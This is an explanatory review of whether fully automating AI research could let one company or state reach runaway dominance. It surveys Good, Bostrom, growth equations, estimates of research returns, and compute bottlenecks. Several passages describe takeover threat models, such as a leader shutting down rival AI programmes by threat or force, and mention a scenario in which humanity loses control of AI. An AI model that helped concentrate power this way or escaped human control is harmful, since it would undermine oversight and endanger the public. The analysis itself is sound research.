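# Sole possession of fully automated AI research as a threshold for runaway dominance

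## What the threshold claims

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to help build the next ones. Some analysts expect this practice to lead to a threshold. If one company or state fully automated AI research while no rival had done so, its systems would build better systems, its lead would grow faster than anyone could close it, and it could end up dominating everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes the view that past this threshold any gap in capability "could only grow over time", so even a small lead at that point becomes insurmountable.

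People inside the industry have made similar claims. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress became fast enough.

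The claim depends on two questions that need separate answers: whether automated research speeds up progress, and whether the speed-up stays with a single actor.

### AI research and its full automation

AI research means all research and development that produces better AI systems, including engineering, experiments, data work and choosing what to study. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts this work by job. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, look for efficiency gains and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get a share of the computing power, or "compute".

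AI research is fully automated when AI systems do all of this at least as well as the best human staff, so that removing the humans would not slow it. This is a much stricter condition than AI writing most of the code, which already happens inside the leading companies, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

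The difference matters because of a rule from computer science, Amdahl's law, which Toner and colleagues apply to research: speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The project then runs at most twice as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the work instantaneously, the ceiling is tenfold. Only when no human task remains does this particular ceiling disappear. (A tenfold speed-up would already be enormous, so the supposed threshold may look more like a steep slope than a line.)

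Human work may also never run out. Some workshop participants had in mind an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep discovering that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. A company could then automate all of today's research tasks and still fall short of full automation.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He favoured building such a machine early and opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on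 it.

The fact that a machine can design a better one doesn't show that the next improvement will come sooner than the last. Improvements may get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast Good's claim as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

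Good's argument compares machines with humanity and does not consider rival builders, so it does not address who would control an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) offers a more specific test, that the leader has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Bostrom called the resulting order, with one decision-making agency at the top, a singleton. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several powers remain.

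In the online discussion of the book under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Grace pointed out that as long as most of a project's improvement comes from outside it, the outside world is presumably improving about as fast. By her reasoning, a project would struggle to pull away until it produced most of its own progress, which helps explain why later writers put the threshold at the automation of research.

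### The claim in four links

Put as a chain, the threshold claim has four links:

1. Full automation makes AI progress accelerate.
2. Compute and other limits do not stop the acceleration.
3. Rivals do not obtain the same means in time.
4. The leader can turn the resulting lead into dominance.

The case for acceleration starts with the size of the automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. Leading companies employ thousands. The automated researchers would improve the software, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers, who would improve the software further. If this cycle sustains acceleration without more chips, it is a software intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns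 work against acceleration, because researchers find the easy discoveries first and large teams duplicate each other's work. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If the gain is smaller, a company could automate all its research and still see progress fade, which Toner and colleagues call a "fizzle".

However many automated researchers there are, they need compute to test their ideas, and a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues add that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow feedback from the physical world. Proponents of the threshold reply that AI would also speed up chip design and production. Perhaps it would, but a developer can start using an improved AI system almost at once, while factories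 and data centres take years to build, so the supply of chips would grow too slowly to keep up with a software explosion.

Even if fully automated AI research makes progress extremely fast, the first company to achieve it may not remain its sole possessor. Rivals may also achieve it, through their own work or through diffusion, the spread of techniques, models or capabilities from the leader by publication, imitation, staff moves, theft or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that competitors might follow with intelligence explosions of their own, and that the first company entrenches a lasting advantage only if its competitors start far enough behind or its initial boost is large enough. In Hadshar's invented scenario for 2029, the rivals' explosions begin within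 months.

Dominance is a further step because it requires the ability to act in the world as well as skill at AI research. Participants at Toner's workshop disagreed about how far that skill would carry over. Some thought it obvious that systems able to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected each new field to require costly data and rounds of trial and error, so that large effects outside a company would lag behind automation inside it.

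In the 2014 discussion, Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold rise in its productivity. After a thousandfold rise, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project needn't outproduce the world if it picks its target well. That seems right for something like cyberattack, where superiority in one narrow area might achieve a lot.

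The chain also depends on the assumption that the leader controls its own systems. Amadori and colleagues treat this assumption as what separates people who expect one actor to dominate from people who expect humanity to lose control altogether.

A person can take every link seriously and still think the conclusion unlikely, because moderate doubts about each link compound. Someone who gave each of the four links a 70% chance, supposing the ones before it held, would give the whole chain about 24%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the figures are only an illustration.

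### Why a growing gap differs from a large one

A few technology companies already hold much of the AI industry, and their position partly reinforces itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. The threshold claim is about whether a lead, even a small one, grows by itself while everyone keeps trying. Market share doesn't measure this, since a company with 80% of a market may be losing ground every month.

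RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) draws the same line between temporary first-mover gains and self-reinforcing ones, and uses the term "decisive economic advantage" only for a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap. In RAND's simulations, data gathered from deployment or profits reinvested in infrastructure can produce divergence without any self-improving AI, so full automation of research isn't the only way to a runaway lead. Full automation would add speed, because a loop that runs in software isn't delayed by customer payments or construction.

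"Gap" can also mean either a calendar lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, or a capability lead, which is the difference in capability between the two at one moment. With steady exponential growth, a constant calendar lead means a constant ratio between leader and follower. When the growth rate rises, the same calendar lead means a rising ratio, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that this happens even if all actors are on the same trajectory.

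Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a developer with a 4.5-month lead has software twice as efficient as its follower's. If both moved ten times as fast, the same 4.5-month lead would contain ten doublings, and the leader's software would be about a thousand times as efficient.

Daniel Kokotajlo applied a version of this argument to history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He judged that a great power 30 years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world, and inferred that if AI made history run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. No power had a 30-year lead at the time. Kokotajlo later added a note that the argument contained "a big mistake", so it deserves little weight as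 a forecast. An obvious worry about any such scaling is that copying may speed up too, which would shrink the lead in calendar time.

A widening capability lead doesn't by itself make catching up impossible, either. A follower on the same path reaches every level the leader reached, 4.5 months later. Software efficiency must also eventually reach physical limits, and a leader that has reached them can't improve it further while the follower closes the gap. The leader can make its lead insurmountable only by lengthening it in calendar time or by using that time to stop the follower. Proponents often have the second route in mind. Amadori and colleagues, for example, describe a leader that shuts down all other AI programmes by threat or force.

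### A company or a state

An actor has sole possession when it alone has full automation and no rival can obtain or use an equivalent. Whether anyone has it depends on what counts as an actor. If only two American companies had full automation, neither would have sole possession, but the United States might, provided its government could direct how at least one of them used it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus mainly on states. They compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most matters, but their nuclear deterrent would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also negate that deterrent, for instance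 with missile defences that would stop any retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

A company starts from a weaker position because it is subject to a government. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its own assets confiscated by force than to succeed in seizing the world's. Grace similarly said that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with its early monopoly on the atomic bomb, but that a small group within the project would have found this hard. Hadshar imagines a company gaining power through the state rather than by defeating it. In this scenario, the government merges all American AI development under one council, and the leading company secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers.

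### Which evidence bears on which link

Growth models fitted to past software progress can help assess whether full automation would accelerate research. A known weakness of these models is that compute grew quickly over the same years, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from research effort. Estimates of the chips and time that experiments need can help assess whether the acceleration would run into limits.

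How fast followers have caught up in the past can help us judge whether rivals would also obtain fully automated AI research, though humans still did much of the research in those years. Models of competition also help, by showing under what conditions a gap widens or closes. There is little to measure about whether a research lead would lead to dominance, and the evidence is largely expert judgement and scenarios.

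Measurements inside AI companies help answer the prior question of how close anyone is to full automation. Detection methods matter because outsiders might not notice when a company crosses the threshold. Toner and colleagues think a company's research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

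## Growth models of self-accelerating AI research

Most people who study whether automated AI research would accelerate use an equation from economics that describes how research produces growth. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe whole economies. Applied to AI, it describes a loop in which better software enlarges the automated workforce, which then improves the software further.

### How the loop can speed up or fade

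*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the loop with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the workforce doubles while the work triples.

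If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes a month and a half, and the third just over a month. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

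Chan and colleagues write the general version with A for the level of software and E for the effective research workforce:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software improves. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software advances. λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and a value below 1 means that they partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the workforce grows in proportion to the software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of E gives the growth rate of software, where c is a constant:

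growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so the threshold is r = 1.

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. At r = 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles software efficiency and therefore the workforce. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, which the doubled workforce finishes in the same time as before. At r = 2, the workforce has quadrupled and finishes that work in half the time.

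### Ten doublings

Suppose software takes six months to double the first time, r never changes, extra researchers don't duplicate work, and nothing else limits research. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, which is 0.79 times at r = 1.5 and 1.19 times at r = 0.8.

| Doubling | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
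| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 28.5 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 148 | 60 | 26 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes a little over two years at r = 1.5 and more than twelve years at r = 0.8. The paths differ little at first, with three doublings taking about 15 months at r = 1.5 and about 22 months at r = 0.8. An observer with noisy data might struggle to tell them apart at that stage.

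Progress can still be fast when r is below 1 if it starts fast enough. Eth and Davidson imagine that a huge automated workforce cuts the first doubling to one month. At r = 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, similar to their rough guess for the current yearly improvement of leading systems, hardware included. Progress would keep slowing after that.

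The value of r also cannot stay constant forever, because a given set of chips can only do so much, and at that limit r would be zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the first systems that can automate AI research to be close to that limit. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, whereas the largest training runs in early 2025 already used close to 10^26. If people can learn to do research with a hundredth of the computation, AI training should have room to improve. It is uncertain how to convert brain activity into computer operations, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

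### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. The crudest method divides the first rate by the second. Eth and Davidson note that the median class of computer algorithm, when applied to large datasets, became about 28% more efficient per year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% per year. This gives an r of about 4, an estimate they advise taking "with an especially large grain of salt".

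Most of the more careful estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) contains several. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) presents newer ones for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a figure for computer vision in simulations of progress after full automation. Eth and Davidson have collected these estimates, as has Tadepalli, who adds a new one.

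| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | – |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | – |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
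| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Efficiency of running AI on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's range runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Only their range for language models is entirely above 1, where progress accelerates. This is some evidence for acceleration, since language models are the most relevant field, but it is only one estimate.

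Eth and Davidson's best guess, which they reach by adjusting the measured values upwards, is that r lies between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. Most measurements cover only a model's basic training. They think that counting later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better tools around the model, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly add another factor of two. Anthropic's informal estimate that these later improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as better training algorithms, gives the first adjustment some support. The second is mostly judgement, and the upper half of their range depends on adjustments like these.

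The data have weaknesses that more years of the same data wouldn't fix. Ho and Whitfill, for example, measure research effort by counting the people who published in a field, which misses those in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. Even with the same figure for efficiency growth, r depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold per year, and gets an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% per year, and dividing by that would give an r above 4. Including experiment compute in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do in one version, would give an r of 0.8.

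Another weakness is that nearly all the estimates measure training efficiency, meaning how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how much compute it takes to run the trained model. OpenAI found that training and running efficiency improved at almost the same rate in image recognition, doubling every 16 and 15 months respectively, which suggests that training efficiency is a reasonable proxy in that field. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for both in language models.

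Rising compute may also have inflated the estimates, since some ideas improve efficiency only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 for everything else over those eleven years. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still find ideas of this kind at its existing scale, but it would lose whatever part of their benefit comes from using more compute each year.

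Finally, the equation may not hold when growth is very fast. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested it against growth of a few per cent per year, far slower than in an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson defend it by analogy with technologies such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. They concede that this evidence is indirect and that a mistake here could turn their analysis "on its head". Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate's data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments would now help more than further analysis of past trends.

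### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central values to work out how quickly a fully automated research effort would speed up. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ − β is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.
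3. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months.

After roughly a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. This is hard to reconcile with researchers getting in each other's way when they work in parallel, which Chan and colleagues list among the frictions, and Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. With the same r and a λ of 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. With a λ of 0.5, it would take nearly four years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also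 depends on how well research can be split among many workers, which nobody has measured for AI researchers.

In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of automated researchers first go to work. If the first doubling took one month, as Eth and Davidson suppose, a further tenfold rise would take about four months. But if r were at the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision or reinforcement learning, the pace would never rise. The estimate of a year and a half depends on one set of central values and assumes that nothing else slows progress.

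### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

The standard equation treats the research workforce as a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to running more copies of a mediocre AI system.

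Tadepalli's model splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Improvement on a task that AI could already do counts as a gain in efficiency. The model holds the chips and the number of human researchers fixed. It counts only inference compute used for research and excludes experiment compute.

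Suppose efficiency rises quickly but capability doesn't. The automated tasks become almost free, and the research waits for the humans. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, the most research that L human researchers can support is:

ceiling = L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At σ = 0, extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is ten times L at σ = 0, as in Amdahl's law, and about 370 times L at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61. Making AI labour cheaper moves research closer to this ceiling, but only more capability can raise it.

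Suppose capability rises but efficiency doesn't. AI can do more kinds of task every month, but the chips supply no more AI labour, so the company spreads the same labour across more tasks. Total research can never exceed the human workforce plus this fixed supply of AI labour, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because without them the number of automated researchers never rises, however versatile each one becomes.

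An explosion therefore requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends only on the smaller of the two.

The efficiency returns correspond to r in earlier studies. Tadepalli estimates them by dividing efficiency growth by research staff growth. Half the weight in the efficiency estimate goes to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This measure improved about 3.2-fold per year (range 1.5 to 6.8). The other half goes to three estimates based on training, which together give about 2.5-fold growth per year. Staff grew about 2.4-fold per year. The ratio of efficiency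 growth to staff growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon reported by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute, then combines this with an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, far above 1.

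This comfortable margin depends on little data. The estimate of how much work lies in very long tasks comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour would cut the key parameter from 1.31 to 0.52 and the capability returns proportionally, to about 1.4. Tadepalli also says that no estimate of σ exists and borrows 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. Setting σ to zero, with no other change, would lower the returns to about 1.35. Making both changes would lower them to about 0.5.

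To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of draws and the capability returns in 85%, so looking at only one of them would overstate the chance of an explosion.

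The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The data are also noisy, come from past AI development and cover mismatched periods, with staff growth measured since late 2022 but running efficiency only from April 2024 to November 2025. They couldn't give a precise probability even if the model were taken literally. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

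The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and that result doesn't depend on exactly how either compares with 1. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and all the other inputs together account for 24%. No explosion happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while one happened in 85% of the fastest fifth. At the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion.

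### Whether automation has to be complete

According to the threshold claim, the decisive moment is when AI can do all of the research. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that need a human shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, but an explosion still happens if the share shrinks fast enough and efficiency keeps up. Two companies that had each automated 95% of their research could therefore have very different prospects, depending on how quickly the last 5% was disappearing. If the model is right, full automation is the wrong threshold to watch, because the speed of automation matters more.

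Earlier studies start from full automation, so they are of little use for a company that has automated only part of its research. This model is more practical because it uses the speed of automation, which a company could measure today. It also fits the "expanding pie" view of research, because a company that never ran out of human work could still accelerate without limit if it automated new work quickly enough.

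But the model's result depends on the assumption that each 1% improvement in technology removes the same percentage of the remaining human work, whether half of the work is left or a thousandth. The last and hardest tasks might not follow this pattern. If AI couldn't learn to choose promising research directions, for instance, the human share would stop shrinking and the ceiling on research would stop rising.

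How much this would matter depends heavily on σ. Suppose automation stalled with 2% of the tasks left. At σ = 0, research could never exceed 50 times what the human staff could do alone. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling would be more than 20,000 times. In the second case, a company would hardly notice that it had failed to finish. In the first, finishing would matter a lot, though a fiftyfold increase would already be far beyond anything seen so far. (Human researchers could help here by moving to the tasks that remained. Eth and Davidson note that if AI did 95% of the tasks, each of the others could get 20 times as much human effort as before.)

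Tadepalli says that the paper isn't about full automation, which would need a different model. Full automation would still matter, because it would remove the capability condition. The company would then need only efficiency returns above 1, the condition that Eth and Davidson and the others set out to test. In these models, full automation is neither necessary for acceleration nor enough to produce it. The objection seems right to me as far as acceleration goes, because the mathematics gives the last task no special role unless that task remains hard to automate for a long time.

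Chan and colleagues, drawing on a 2026 paper by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, report that the gains from automation are still too small to sustain acceleration but are probably getting close to the level needed.

### Feedback from other sectors

The models described so far hold the stock of chips fixed, but AI would also improve chip design and the rest of the economy, which would supply more compute for AI research. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models these feedback loops by treating AI as one sector in a network whose sectors benefit from each other's discoveries. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

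A much simpler case than their model shows why combining software and hardware research matters. Suppose one automated workforce does both, and its size depends on software efficiency multiplied by the power of the available chips. Each time cumulative research doubles, software efficiency doubles r times and chip power also doubles some number of times, so the number of workforce doublings is the sum of the two. Progress accelerates if that sum is above 1. With an r of 0.8, software progress would slow on its own, but a contribution of 0.2 from hardware would keep it from slowing.

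Historical returns to hardware research look much higher than that. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they think both may be somewhat too high. But the simple case ignores construction delays, so an r below 1 would still be evidence against a sudden explosion. It wouldn't settle whether AI progress accelerates over a decade.

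### The shape and duration of an explosion

If r stays above 1, software reaches infinity on a definite date in the standard equation. In the example with r = 1.5, that date is about 29 months after the start, less than three months after the tenth doubling. Nobody expects this to happen, but growth towards infinity in the equation can make explosions look more extreme than they would be.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) focuses on the generation time, which is how long one pass around the loop takes. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation doubles the software in the r = 1.5 example, the 20th generation takes little more than two days and the 30th about five hours. Ord concludes that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than the recent economic models suggest.

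Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, a possibility that Ord thinks others have neglected. Suppose the nth doubling takes six months divided by n, so that the first takes six months, the second three and the third two. Ten doublings would take less than 18 months, which is faster than in the r = 1.5 example. But the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so software never becomes infinite. During the first two years, the difference between the two curves would hardly matter to people living through them.

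Ord finds it particularly likely that generation times have a minimum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how an explosion would then pass through several phases. While humans do all the research, progress is exponential. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. It slows as the software approaches its maximum level.

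A floor on generation time can still allow a very large explosion. If no generation could take less than a month, the r = 1.5 path would stop accelerating at about the ninth doubling, but software would then improve about 4,000-fold per year until it neared its limit. With a six-month floor, progress in this example would not accelerate, and software would improve fourfold each year. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord thought that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an explosion, though he found the possibility credible. Much depends on how short a generation can become, which depends largely on how long experiments and training runs have to take.

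## Compute and time as limits on automated research

Full automation would give a company far more researchers, but it wouldn't give it more chips or make a training run finish sooner. If chips or time are scarce enough, the first company to fully automate its research would gain much less than the threshold claim implies.

### Three uses of compute

A developer can use its chips to run automated researchers, test their ideas, or train the final model. Tadepalli distinguishes these uses and models only the first.

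Compute for running automated researchers is probably the least likely to run short. Chan and colleagues estimate a workforce of millions from two figures. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens on average in tests of AI research skills that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the first by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for roughly a tenfold error in either direction.

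Automated researchers would have to share the chips available for experiments. If a company with 2,000 human researchers replaced them with 20 million automated ones, each would have a ten-thousandth of the experiment compute that a human researcher has now. The company could free chips for experiments by running only 2 million automated researchers or by training a smaller final model, but its total number of chips would stay the same.

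### More researchers, no more chips

Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers and 1,000 chips hires 900 more researchers but can't get more chips. If every idea needs a test on ten chips, the original staff already keep all the chips busy, and the newcomers add nothing. But if the newcomers can rule out bad ideas in advance and design better tests, the laboratory gets more out of the same chips.

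The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily researchers can take the place of chips. (Tadepalli's σ measures the same thing between research tasks.) At zero, research needs the two in a fixed proportion. Below 1, extra researchers help, but the chips set a ceiling on how much. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Economists usually describe this with the following formula, here with equal weights for chips and researchers:

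research = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table gives the amount of research, as a multiple of the starting amount, when only the number of researchers grows.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
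| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

With ten times the researchers, the rows don't differ much. With a thousand times as many, a small difference in elasticity matters a lot.

Epoch AI once argued that a software explosion would soon die out, using an estimate from American manufacturing of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital. At that value, progress could reach at most about five times its starting pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, replies that estimates from other industries are a poor guide. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to capital varied about twofold, while automation could change it many thousandfold. They also measure only the effect of more workers, but automated researchers might be smarter and faster too. In a survey of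 eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Forethought also notes that long-run estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Automated researchers might do this in days or weeks. Forethought's best guess for AI research is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, partly because its author, after talking to AI researchers, judges a ceiling below tenfold implausible. A sceptic could still accept a low ceiling. Even with its own best guess, Forethought put the chance of a software explosion at only 10–40%, defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (raw compute multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year without new hardware.

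### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on AI companies. They assembled 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their model extends the standard growth equation by making research effort depend on both chips and researchers. With λ and β as in that equation, software progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates without limit under these conditions:

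- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
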